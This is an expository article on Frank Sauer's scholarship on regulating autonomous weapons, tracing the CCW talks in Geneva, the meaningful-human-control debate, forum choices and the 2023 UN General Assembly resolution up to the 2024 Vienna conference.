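# Frank Sauer on UN General Assembly resolutions and autonomous weapons talks outside the CCW

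## Frank Sauer and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2019

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons, which they call "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty through which states ban or restrict weapons they consider needlessly cruel or indiscriminate. By the end of 2019 the talks had produced eleven guiding principles but no binding rules.

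Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University Munich, has written about the talks since their first meeting. He wants binding law that keeps people in control of the use of force, and much of his work is about why states struggle to agree on it.

### Sauer's work and affiliations

Sauer took his doctorate at Goethe University Frankfurt and wrote a book on why the United States has not used its nuclear weapons again. He is Head of Research at the Metis Institute, which belongs to the Bundeswehr University and works on strategy and foresight, according to the institute's profile *PD Dr. Frank Sauer*. Since February 2023 he has held the title of Privatdozent, which German universities give to scholars who have qualified for a professorship. His research with the political scientist Elvira Rosert on regulating weapon autonomy won the Bernard Brodie Prize in 2022.

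Sauer is also a party to the debate, and he writes about Geneva as a well-informed participant who has taken a side. In 2010 he joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of scholars formed the year before, and he disclosed his membership in print as early as 2014. ICRAC later helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that has pressed for a treaty since April 2013. The ICRC's author page *Frank Sauer* lists him as a senior advisor to the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, an expert group that studies what human control means in practice, and as a member of a commission on the responsible use of technology in a planned European combat aircraft system. He coordinated the task force behind Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2018 study for Germany's Heinrich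 Böll Foundation. The foundation used the task force to advocate a global ban.

### Autonomy as a function of a weapon

Armed forces divide an attack into a targeting cycle of six steps: find a target, fix its position, track it, select it, engage it, and assess the result. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) defines an autonomous weapon as one that completes the whole cycle without human intervention. A drone that flies itself between waypoints does not qualify, because it automates only part of the finding step. The steps that matter are selecting a target and engaging it, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the critical functions. The US Defense Department and the ICRC had both adopted this functional understanding before Sauer. The ICRC (2026) explained in a position paper that the person who activates such a weapon therefore cannot determine in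 advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

An air-defence system such as Patriot detects an incoming missile by radar. If the crew has set it to do so, its software then selects the missile as a target and fires, because a person would be too slow. A small armed drone could circle over a town, compare what its camera registers with a stored profile of a human being, and attack whatever matches. Both are autonomous weapons because they perform the same critical functions. The Israeli Harpy munition, which loiters over an area and attacks radar installations, falls between them. Sauer treats Harpy as proof that the debate concerns weapons that already exist.

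Sauer came to this view in stages. In 2014 he called the air defences of the time automatic rather than autonomous. In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), he still found the distinction helpful, though he granted that it was artificial and left out a large grey area. In 2018 he dropped it, pointing out in *Künstliche Intelligenz in den Streitkräften* that Patriot had always been capable of autonomy in its critical functions and that hardly anyone had noticed. His 2021 article adds that engineers have no agreed line between "automatic" and "autonomous".

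The change has a cost, which he admits: some people may find it odd to call a decades-old missile defence fully autonomous. It also removes the escape route of governments that had wanted the label "automatic" in order to keep their defensive systems out of the discussion. Sauer would protect those systems by an explicit exception instead. His 2018 proposal for the German armed forces would have allowed them to operate only

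- under time pressure, against direct attack by inanimate military objects,
- with a few predictable, pre-programmed actions,
- in fairly clear surroundings where the risk to civilians is very low,
- from a fixed installation such as a ship or a camp.

He had used nearly these same features in 2016 to distinguish "automatic" weapons. The criteria for whether a system belonged in the debate at all had become conditions on how soldiers may use it.

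Sauer objects to the term LAWS for the same reason. He argues that lethality cannot be the test, because non-lethal force also raises concerns and states have banned lasers designed to blind. "Autonomy" suggests a machine that reflects and can bear responsibility. He keeps using the abbreviation because everyone else does. He objects more strongly to the search for a definition that would separate LAWS from all other weapons. For older arms control agreements, negotiators defined a tank or a missile and then counted them. But autonomy depends largely on software. Armies can add it to old hardware, switch it on and off, or spread it across a network of machines, and an inspector cannot see it from outside the weapon. Some delegations in Geneva still regard a shared definition as the necessary first step. Sauer thinks the attempt was misconceived from the start and that some governments deliberately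 complained about the missing definition to justify delay.

A functional definition covers both missile defence systems and drones operating over towns, though, so a treaty needs other rules to distinguish between them.

### Human control and the two-tier approach

Those rules should secure what is usually called "meaningful human control", which means that people must keep enough understanding of a weapon's use of force, and enough influence over it, through the weapon's design and the way they use it. Article 36, a British organisation in the Campaign, introduced the phrase in 2013 in reply to a 2012 Pentagon directive that called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Critics objected that the directive's wording could let an armed force decide that the appropriate level in some situations is none.

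Sauer took up the phrase early. In a 2014 report for the series Global Governance Spotlight, he called it an empty signifier and expected states that wanted room for manoeuvre to fight for an undemanding interpretation. He still held that an operator needs at least sufficient information about the target, control over the weapon, a way to judge its effects, and enough time to think. Without these, control is reduced to pressing a button when prompted by a screen.

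By 2021 Sauer had a fuller answer, which divided human control into two parts. Control by design is a minimum standard that engineers build into the weapon and its displays. Control in use depends on the situation, so "there is no one-size-fits-all standard". A frigate's combat system, for example, fires only at incoming anti-ship missiles, the crew runs it in autonomous mode for brief periods, and the open sea around it holds little else that it could hit. Sauer counts it as under human control even while the software selects and engages targets. But if a tank uses AI to speed up targeting in a city, he thinks a person who understands the situation must trigger every shell.

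Sauer's hardest case is the same frigate under mass attack by missiles and possibly piloted aircraft, where the crew's reliance on autonomous fire might kill people. He says this could be acceptable after the fact, as desperate self-defence, but he rejects any general practice of letting software decide to kill. In his view, such a practice violates human dignity, whether the person killed is a civilian or a soldier.

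Sauer concedes that an obligation that varies with the circumstances is harder to write down than a ban on an object. In 2016 he argued for a preventive ban and described it and human control as two sides of the same coin. In 2021 he preferred the word "regulation" because he expected new law to consist mainly of a positive duty to retain human control.

The two-tier approach combines both ideas. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, an online teaching unit that draws on Sauer's work, describes its structure. The first tier prohibits some uses of autonomy outright. The ICRC and numerous states would include here all weapons with target profiles that represent human beings, and weapons whose effects nobody can foresee or control. The second tier permits autonomous force against other targets, such as military objects, within limits on time and space and with human control ensured in design and use.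 The drone over the town falls under the prohibition, and the frigate's missile defence under the regulations. Article 36, in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, read the ICRC's recommendations as a sign of an emerging consensus on this structure. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the Geneva talks, the approach had broad backing there by 2024, but Russia objected to it.

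### What one objection can do

Whether one country's objection matters depends on the forum. The CCW is a framework treaty whose main text holds general provisions, while the prohibitions are in five separate protocols. A state joining the treaty must accept at least two of them. Protocol IV, which banned blinding lasers in 1995 before armies had fielded them, was the model for those who wanted a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, the membership list kept by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), showed 128 parties in March 2025, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. About sixty UN members, including Iran, Indonesia and North Korea, have neither signed nor joined.

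All parties to the CCW must agree before a protocol can be added, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. They decide by consensus, which in practice means that no state formally objects, as two UN disarmament officials, Ebo and Prizeman (2026), explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. A government may let a text pass even if it dislikes it, or it may block the text alone. The rule also applies to procedure. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the members' annual meeting unless the others restricted the participation of observers, so the members held the whole meeting in informal mode, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

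Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traces the consensus rule to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. That set a precedent, although the UN's legal office advised in 1995 that it did not bind later conferences. Rosert proposed voting by two-thirds majority, with consensus kept as an aim. She also gave the case for the existing practice, which is that it draws in reluctant states and that governments are more likely to comply with norms they have accepted. The expert group on LAWS is formally required to work and adopt its report by consensus, under the mandate recorded in United Nations (2022).

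In the General Assembly in New York, by contrast, every UN member has a seat and a vote, and a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of the largest military powers. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the First Committee, where votes are routine. Ebo and Prizeman report that 49 of the 63 proposals the committee adopted at the eightieth session went to a vote. The resolutions are only recommendations, however, and do not bind states. Diplomats are also less likely to accept wording from a contested resolution as agreed language in later negotiations.

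### From the first expert meeting to the guiding principles

The CCW's members decided in November 2013 to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons, and representatives of 87 countries met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Sauer and Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and fellow arms control researcher, described the meeting in *Autonome Waffensysteme*. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See asked for a ban. Sauer and Altmann call all five CCW parties, though Egypt has only signed the treaty. No state defended developing such weapons, but the Czech Republic, Israel and the United States suggested that the weapons might have advantages. Many other states, including Germany, said they wanted to preserve meaningful human control.

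The sharpest dispute was over law. The invited legal experts, who like all the panel speakers were men, largely agreed that the law of war need not be an obstacle to autonomous weapons. They did not rule out that machines might one day tell civilians from combatants and judge whether an attack is proportionate. Lawyers and roboticists in the audience objected, some vehemently. They doubted that anyone could program such judgements in the foreseeable future, and asked who would be held responsible for an unlawful death when the law presupposes a human agent.

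In his Global Governance Spotlight report, Sauer noted how quickly the subject had reached the agenda and offered two possible explanations, without choosing between them. Governments might be genuinely worried and eager to show that the CCW could still act after its failure to agree on cluster munitions. Or states with an interest in the weapons might be using the process to let their opponents' efforts fail.

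Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016. Before the CCW's review conference of December 2016, Sauer set out four possible results: a binding ban, restrictions short of a ban, a non-binding code of conduct, or nothing. He added that if the process ended without a result, like-minded states could pursue a ban by other means, as others had done with landmines. He urged the conference to create a group of governmental experts with a strong mandate to prepare new law. The conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all member states, but gave it a weaker mandate than he had hoped. United Nations (2017) records ten days of meetings for that year, under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, and a requirement that the group submit a report.

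By August 2018, 26 states were demanding a ban, up from 14 in 2016, and Austria had become one of the most active. The United States and Russia rejected any regulation. Germany and France sought a middle course that would begin with a political declaration and move step by step towards something firmer. Sauer thought this made sense, given that the alternatives were an immediate ban or complete standstill, but he saw a danger that the talks could end up going no further than the non-binding declaration. He advised Germany to press for a mandate to negotiate.

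In November 2019, the CCW's members adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Article 36 (2019) found that the list added only one paragraph to the version the experts had finished a year earlier, and that France and Germany were now presenting the principles elsewhere as a political declaration. The German foreign ministry even called them "politically binding regulation". Read alongside Sauer's 2018 warning, this suggests that a first step was starting to be treated as the last, though the comparison is an inference and not Sauer's own.

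Sauer criticized the content of the eleven principles because, by his count, only five were legal in nature and none mentioned ethics. But he credited the 2019 meeting with changing the experts' task. The experts, who had previously only had to talk and report, now had to deliver "aspects of the normative and operational framework" on LAWS in time for the next review conference in 2021. By then some thirty countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty at once. Russia held that faithfully applying existing law would be enough.

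## Sauer's case for regulation and the choice of forum, 2020 to early 2023

In November 2019 the CCW's members gave their experts two years to work out parts of a framework on autonomous weapons, but the pandemic soon disrupted the meetings. Sauer set out his whole argument in *Stepping back from the brink*, which appeared online in February 2021 in an issue of the International Review of the Red Cross dated April 2020. He argues that binding rules are hard to reach through the CCW, but that the world needs them regardless and that they are feasible.

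### Why agreement is difficult

Autonomous weapons are hard to regulate partly because the old method of defining a weapon and counting it does not work for them. Sauer argues that diplomats therefore need new language for a rule about whether a person or a machine performs each step of an attack. He saw some progress by 2020, because more and more governments were discussing human control instead of categories of weapon.

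The rest of the difficulty is the weapons' military value. A weapon that needs no radio link to an operator is harder to detect, and an enemy has no link to jam or hijack. One person can send out dozens or hundreds of them, and they can attack in swarms. They also react without the delay of a remote command, and Sauer thinks this speed is arguably the main reason armed forces want autonomy. Advocates also see a humanitarian benefit, arguing that machines do not panic or seek revenge and might one day tell civilians from combatants better than soldiers do.

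Earlier bans required armed forces to give up much less than a ban on autonomous weapons would. Blinding lasers were an exotic niche weapon, and other weapons could at least partly replace landmines and cluster munitions. Autonomy is useful in almost any weapon, so interest in it extends well beyond the five permanent members of the Security Council to countries such as Israel, Australia and India, which hopes to catch up by skipping a stage of development. The later teaching unit *Autonomy in weapons systems* compares the expected change to the move from the horse to the combustion engine. It identifies the military significance of autonomy as the main obstacle and describes conceptual struggles as less pressing than they once were.

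The timing was also bad, in what Sauer called an "arms control winter". The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had ended, the nuclear deal with Iran was faltering, and the last bilateral nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia was close to expiring. With Trump, Xi and Putin in power, he expected no breakthrough soon.

### The risks on the other side

Sauer does not dispute that autonomy brings short-term military gains. He argues that the longer-term risks outweigh them, even for the great powers.

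No country is likely to keep a lead in autonomous weapons, because autonomy is mostly software, which others can steal or copy at almost no cost. Drones had already spread quickly. By Sauer's figures, 38 countries had armed drones and twelve had used them in strikes. An army that adopts autonomous weapons should therefore expect to face them, and it also takes on new weaknesses. A few strips of reflective tape on a stop sign can mislead a self-driving car, and a battlefield opponent will look for similar tricks.

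His greater worry is escalation. On financial markets, trading algorithms sometimes react to one another in ways that nobody intended, and prices collapse within moments. Opposing autonomous weapons could likewise react to one another and start shooting before anyone could intervene. In a war game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, players set their systems to full automation to signal resolve, and in one case the systems escalated a situation in which the humans had not meant to use force. Sauer contrasts this with the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 relied on a gut feeling and his experience of an unreliable system to judge that a satellite warning of American nuclear missiles was a false alarm.

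A war game and an analogy with markets show that such an accident is possible, but they give little indication of how likely it is. Sauer is similarly careful about nuclear weapons. The US Navy was testing Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship designed to follow submarines. A government that feared for its missile submarines might feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. Sauer grants that experts dispute whether such ships could make submarines detectable throughout the oceans, but answers that the perception of risk alone would create distrust.

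The ethical argument is that a person killed by an algorithm's decision has been treated as an object. Critics reply that human dignity has several meanings and no agreed definition. Sauer points out that the law of war already depends on concepts that are hard to define, such as proportionality. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that the state may not use the passengers as mere instruments, even to save others.

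The two arguments support different parts of a treaty. Dignity is a reason to prohibit weapons that target people, however accurate they become, but it doesn't apply to attacks on a missile or an empty radar station. Limits on autonomous attacks against military objects must be justified mainly by the danger of escalation and of harm to people nearby. Those limits would also require the major armed forces to give up more than a ban on targeting people would.

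### How feasible is regulation?

Since governments lacked the will to regulate, Sauer hoped that the public would push them to do it. Surveys published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found that opposition to autonomous weapons had grown from 56 per cent in 2016 to 61 per cent in 2018. Most opponents objected on moral grounds, which suggested to him that the dignity argument could mobilise people. But the surveys also found 60 per cent opposition in Russia, and this had not stopped its government from being the most prominent opponent of new law.

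Sauer proposed three steps for the CCW. Governments would first agree on wording that affirms human control. They would then compare case studies of particular weapons and situations, which he thought the expert group was uniquely suited to do. Finally, they would draw up a scheme that sets minimum standards for a weapon's design and varies the required supervision with the target, the surroundings and the length of the mission.

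This plan shows that states could write workable rules, but not that they would accept them. Sauer himself thought the process unlikely to yield more than "soft law", such as a political declaration, and considered a complete breakdown possible. He still had hope for the longer term because great powers had restrained themselves before, over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear precedent supports that hope less than it seems to, because by his own account the American and Soviet agreements relied on counting rules and verification, while nobody can tell from outside how autonomous a weapon is. A government that fears its rivals will cheat therefore has a reason to refuse the rules even if it shares his view of the risks.

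### The comparison with blinding lasers and landmines

If pressure had to come from below, the Campaign's strategy mattered a great deal. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared that strategy with those of the campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. They chose these two cases because people often liken autonomous weapons to blinding lasers and landmines, and because states banned the lasers inside the CCW and the landmines outside it. They compared the campaigns on three dimensions from research on how international norms arise: how campaigners present the issue, whom they mobilise, and which institution they work through.

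| | Blinding lasers, banned 1995 | Landmines, banned 1997 | Autonomous weapons, as of May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Permanent blindness, a familiar and dreaded injury | Lost limbs, with photographs and hospital data | No characteristic injury and no images of victims |
| Legal argument | Unnecessary suffering | Failure to spare civilians | No clear breach of an existing rule |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France, later the United States | Canada, with a broad group of partners | Thirty supporters but no leading state |
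| Forum | CCW, by consensus | Separate process with two-thirds voting | CCW, by consensus |

The Campaign mobilised people well, with 160 member organisations in 66 countries and the support of the UN Secretary-General. Rosert and Sauer found the analogy weakest in how campaigners presented the issue. Anyone can recognise a landmine, whereas autonomous weapons have no typical form. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it makes the subject sound like science fiction and helps opponents call the talks premature. The claim that machines cannot distinguish civilians from combatants could stop being true as the technology improves.

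They therefore advised the Campaign to put human dignity first and to demand a positive duty of human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. The Campaign had already begun to adopt the second idea in its 2019 treaty proposal.

Rosert and Sauer thought the process was "not (yet) ripe" for a move to another forum. Theory suggested that a norm spreads rapidly once about a third of all states back it, including influential ones. The thirty CCW members in support were too few, and Canada and Norway, which had led earlier efforts, were fairly quiet. But the number alone is not decisive. Rosert and Sauer report that only 25 states had backed a declaration on cluster munitions when Norway launched its successful process in 2006. In their view, that case differed because the 25 included several European middle powers and momentum was growing.

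They proposed staying in the CCW and challenging its consensus practice by pressing for majority votes. This would have removed any single state's veto over the text, but Russia and the United States could still have refused to join the resulting protocol, leaving the problem of absent military powers unsolved.

Both earlier campaigns in the study ended in a treaty, so the comparison cannot show whether failed campaigns had the same features. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that they cannot rank the factors behind success or say which combination is sufficient.

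### The case for leaving the CCW

By September 2021, three months before the next review conference, Sauer was a little more hopeful about the substance. His essay for the ICRC's blog welcomed the ICRC's recent call for binding rules (Sauer, 2021). He expected that call to carry weight, as the ICRC's position had on landmines and blinding lasers, and he saw governments converging on a combination of prohibitions and regulations. But at least a handful of states had made clear in August that they would block progress. If the conference produced nothing tangible, he predicted, calls to move the talks elsewhere would "most certainly increase", and the CCW would once again have served only as an incubator.

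The conference failed to produce a negotiating mandate. Most members wanted a binding instrument, but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). The members only told the experts to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures, again by consensus. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the experts' agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly due to sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. The dispute took up two of the five meeting days and forced the group to meet informally on the other three.

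*A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, published in World Politics Review, noted that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had each left the CCW after one failed review conference, while the campaign against autonomous weapons had stayed for two. In its report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch now urged governments to leave the CCW by one of two routes.

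The first route is an independent process led by willing states. In October 1996, 75 states met in Ottawa after the CCW had agreed to only weak limits on landmines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Governments had to endorse that aim to take full part in the final negotiations; others could only observe. The rules allowed two-thirds votes on substance, but the negotiators never needed one and finished within the deadline. Norway followed the same model for cluster munitions. It announced its process on the last day of the CCW's 2006 review conference, and 107 states adopted the convention in Dublin in May 2008.

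The other route begins with a vote in the General Assembly. For the nuclear ban, a group of governments first held three conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, in 2013 and 2014. The Assembly set up a working group in 2015, and in 2016, with 123 states in favour, it convened a conference to negotiate a treaty. The resolution created a forum with its own two-thirds rule rather than banning the weapons itself. In July 2017 the delegates adopted the treaty with one abstention and one vote against, which would have blocked it under a consensus rule.

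Human Rights Watch recommended either the General Assembly or an independent process, without choosing between them. Both allow states to set a shared aim and a deadline, and to decide by vote. The Assembly has the authority of the UN and includes every member state, but its nuclear conference shut campaigners and the ICRC out of the closed meetings on the final text. The independent processes were more open, but some governments doubted their legitimacy. Human Rights Watch replied that the landmine treaty, which the UN helps to administer, had 164 parties by late 2022, compared with 126 for the CCW.

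Some treaty supporters also feared that leaving while proposals were still under discussion in Geneva would look like bad faith. Human Rights Watch saw no conflict, since the CCW talks could continue in parallel. It added that the 2019 guiding principles describe the CCW as "an appropriate framework", which does not rule out others.

### A treaty without the main military powers

The main objection to talks outside the CCW is that the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons would stay out. Defenders of the CCW value it because all the major military powers take part. China, Russia and the United States joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty, and the nuclear-armed states did not attend the negotiations on the nuclear ban. Sauer's account of military value strengthens the objection, since it implies that these governments would have more to lose from a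 ban on autonomy than they had from a ban on landmines.

Human Rights Watch replied that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon and so influence governments that never sign. The record on landmines supports this. Rosert and Sauer write that the landmine treaty has almost completely halted the use, production and trade of these weapons, and they cite research that even non-members feel pressure to comply. Human Rights Watch reported that many of the 47 non-members with cluster munitions were phasing them out. Its evidence on the nuclear ban is weaker, because it says the treaty has strengthened norms but names no nuclear-armed state that has changed its behaviour. Sauer judged that the treaty's effect on nuclear arms control was still unclear.

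It is doubtful how far the landmine record applies to autonomous weapons. Stigma worked against landmines because people could see the injuries and identify the weapon that caused them. Rosert and Sauer's own comparison shows that neither is true of autonomous weapons, and an army could deny that a strike was autonomous. A treaty might still bind its members, shape what their armed forces buy and give critics a standard to invoke, but on this evidence it would probably have less influence on states that stayed outside it. The humanitarian model has also come under strain since. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) is a guide to adapting it for campaigns in "challenging times".

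### Sauer's turn to national rules

Sauer did not join the call to leave the CCW. In 2020 he and Rosert wanted to reform it from within. A few months later he thought it was too early to say whether another forum should take over, or which one. In September 2021 he predicted calls for a move but did not endorse them. He advocated new binding law throughout, but he did not ask for a negotiating mandate from the General Assembly in any of these texts.

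By 2022 Sauer no longer expected much from the CCW talks in Geneva. In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, written for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, he called it pointless to keep waiting for an international decision. Consensus had been out of reach even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He thought it very unlikely that the UN would soon agree on guardrails that the permanent members of the Security Council also supported, and he did not discuss a treaty without those members.

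Sauer proposed that Germany reverse the order and regulate its own forces first, so that it could argue more credibly for an international agreement. Its last three coalition agreements had rejected weapons beyond human control in a sentence or short passage, but the country had no official strategy. The Pentagon was already revising its 2012 directive, and the French defence ministry had adopted an ethics committee's report as its guideline. Sauer argued that the lack of a strategy hurt Germany in its dealings with allies and in joint projects such as the European combat aircraft system.

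The directive he had in mind would require effective human control over all the Bundeswehr's weapons, though such control need not mean steering them remotely. Germany would renounce systems that cannot meet this requirement and any that exclusively target people by features such as face, gait or body temperature. The armed forces would then turn these principles into procedures for each setting, from a frigate to an infantry platoon.

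Sauer claimed that none of this would put Germany at a military disadvantage. That claim can be tested against his own list of the benefits of autonomy. Under the directive, a frigate could still defend itself against hypersonic missiles at machine speed, a use of autonomy on which armed forces already depend. Weapons could also attack military objects autonomously as long as humans kept control.

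The claim is harder to defend for a loitering munition that infantry use in a city. Here Sauer would require a person to select and engage every target. The soldiers would lose the speed he had called the main attraction of autonomy, and they would again need a link that an enemy can jam. An opponent without such rules could keep both advantages. He answers that autonomous weapons directed against people are out of the question for the Bundeswehr anyway. That is a political and ethical choice, and it does not show that forgoing these weapons brings no military disadvantage. Sauer is more cautious in the text than in its heading, writing that other countries' lack of restraint hardly matters militarily.

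His argument that the technology is unreliable is better. Self-driving cars still failed in unfamiliar situations in 2022, and image recognition was easy to deceive. For their own protection, soldiers might therefore want a person to choose the targets. But this argument weakens as the machines improve, and he and Rosert had criticized the Campaign's case for the same fault. Germany could reasonably accept the remaining disadvantage. Governments that do want autonomous weapons for fighting in cities would have to give up more, and Germany's example alone would give them little reason to do so.

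## The first General Assembly resolution and the Vienna conference, November 2023 to April 2024

While Sauer was urging Germany to write its own rules, Austria was raising autonomous weapons at the UN in New York. In 2022 it delivered a joint statement in the First Committee, backed by 70 states, as the Austrian diplomat Andreas Bilgeri recounts in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A year later it put forward a draft resolution with 42 co-sponsors. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric had just called on states to negotiate a treaty by 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), but Austria's draft asked for much less.

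### The text of Resolution 78/241

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), better known as Resolution 78/241, is two pages long. In the preamble the Assembly affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons. It expresses concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, but it also recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. In the four operative paragraphs, the Assembly

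- stresses the urgent need to address the problem, "in particular through" the expert group in Geneva,
- asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and submit a substantive report to its next session,
- asks him to invite views from the ICRC, campaigners, scientists, industry and others, and to annex them,
- puts autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of that session.

The Assembly asked for a report and named the CCW's expert group as the main forum for further work. It did not ban or limit any weapon, call for a treaty or open negotiations, whereas in 2016 it had convened a conference to negotiate the nuclear ban. The resolution's agenda item was probably its most consequential part, because it guaranteed that states would return to the subject in a body that decides by majority. The report also let governments outside the CCW state their views.

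### Who voted for what

The committee voted on 1 November 2023 and the full Assembly on 22 December.

| | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 164 | 152 |
| Against | 5: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Abstaining | 8: China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 11: the same eight, with Madagascar, Niger and South Sudan |

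Ten fewer countries voted in December, which accounts for most of the fall in support.

The large majority included several states that did not want to leave Geneva, as the delegates' explanations in the United Nations' meeting record, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), show. The United States voted in favour but rejected any "parallel process" that would weaken the expert group. Japan, Australia, South Korea and Poland also voted in favour but insisted that the CCW or its experts should stay at the centre. Poland argued that other forums often lack the technical and diplomatic capacity, and that they neglect the balance between humanitarian concerns and military necessity. South Africa supported the resolution as a whole but abstained on the request for a report, partly out of respect for the Geneva process.

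Other supporters wanted more from the General Assembly. Brazil thought the Geneva talks might benefit from the views of a wider audience, and Indonesia welcomed a dialogue that included countries outside the CCW. Egypt blamed the lack of results on some states' "misguided belief" that they could keep absolute dominance in the field.

Russia called the expert group the only ideal forum and said it opposed any legally binding instrument. Its delegate added that autonomous weapons can be more effective than a human operator and reduce error. India, which also voted against the resolution, objected to duplicated work. China abstained and warned that a new discussion in the Assembly would be harmful.

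The committee also voted on eleven paragraphs separately. No country voted against the paragraph that gives the expert group priority or against the request for a report, but Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against inviting outside organisations to contribute and against the agenda item. They seem to have objected less to a report than to a continuing role for the Assembly and for campaigners.

Iran and Türkiye complained that nobody had defined the weapons, and China said the draft confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons". Sauer has no known comment on these statements, but his earlier work can be applied to both complaints. He regards the search for a definition that separates autonomous weapons from other weapons as misconceived, and he rejects lethality as a test.

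The vote also does not settle his 2022 prediction that the UN was very unlikely to agree soon on guardrails that the permanent members of the Security Council would support, because the resolution contained no guardrails. Even so, one permanent member voted against it, another abstained, and a third supported it while defending the forum where it could block a treaty.

On 17 November, between the two votes, the CCW's members gave their experts a new mandate to meet for up to 20 days over 2024 and 2025 and formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. Human Rights Watch pointed out that this was still not a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Pressure from the General Assembly may have helped produce the stronger wording, but the order of events alone is not enough to show that it did.

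### Sauer's interviews and the Metis study

On 14 December, eight days before the Assembly voted, the Future of Life Institute released a long podcast interview with Sauer, *Frank Sauer on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023). The institute is an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The topics ranged from cheap defences against drones to the danger that soldiers will trust machines too much. The last chapter, which starts after an hour and a half, is titled "Political possibilities", but the title doesn't show what he thought of the resolution.

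In February 2024 Sauer was the guest on two episodes of the podcast Artificial Intelligence and You. The show notes list human and machine decisions in combat, strategic defence and the risk of nuclear destabilisation, but not the UN talks. There is no known comment by him on Resolution 78/241 from these months.

Sauer's main publication of the period, *Artificial intelligence in the armed forces* (Metis Institute, 2024), deals with the German armed forces. He and his co-author Julian Werner describe a good and a bad way for soldiers and machines to work together. They call the good one a centaur, after the creature with a human head on a horse's body. A loitering munition helps to find a military target, a person who knows the situation examines it and decides, and the munition then attacks. The bad one is a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. In this case, a battle management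 system generates targets so quickly that an officer approves one every minute, or even every second, without understanding the circumstances, and so remains formally responsible but no longer controls anything.

A treaty that only required a human to approve each attack would permit the minotaur. Sauer and Werner therefore set three conditions for meaningful human control. Operators must understand how the system works and be able to predict its effects, they must be able to step in at any time if necessary, and as a result they must be able to take legal and ethical responsibility.

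The second condition is hard to reconcile with one of the main military uses of autonomy. Sauer and Werner discuss the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition. A software update enabled it to select and engage targets by itself, so jamming can no longer stop it on its final approach. But an operator cannot call back a drone that keeps attacking after it loses its radio link. Sauer and Werner write that NATO forces would never have accepted such a system, and most likely would not have accepted similar Ukrainian software either. If so, NATO forces would be giving up a capability that both sides in a major war found worth having. This is a stronger objection to Sauer's claim that regulation brings no military disadvantage than any he had to answer in 2022.

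Sauer and Werner again call for a German policy document. They say it need not close off options too early, because it would set out abstract principles and the government could update it. They also observe that Western countries' ideas about the necessary guardrails do not differ very much. They do not mention the resolution, the CCW or the conference that opened in Vienna the same month. The study is about how an army should use AI, so the omission need not mean that Sauer thought diplomacy pointless.

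### The Vienna conference

Austria held the conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", in Vienna's Hofburg palace on 29 and 30 April 2024. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's disarmament director, had explained its purpose two weeks earlier at a webinar of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research institute. According to VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024), he wanted a broader discussion than the expert group's mandate allowed, with more states and more of civil society, and he hoped to build pressure for new rules. He planned for the conference to end with a chair's summary rather than a negotiated outcome. The chair would send the summary to the Secretary-General for the report the Assembly had requested.

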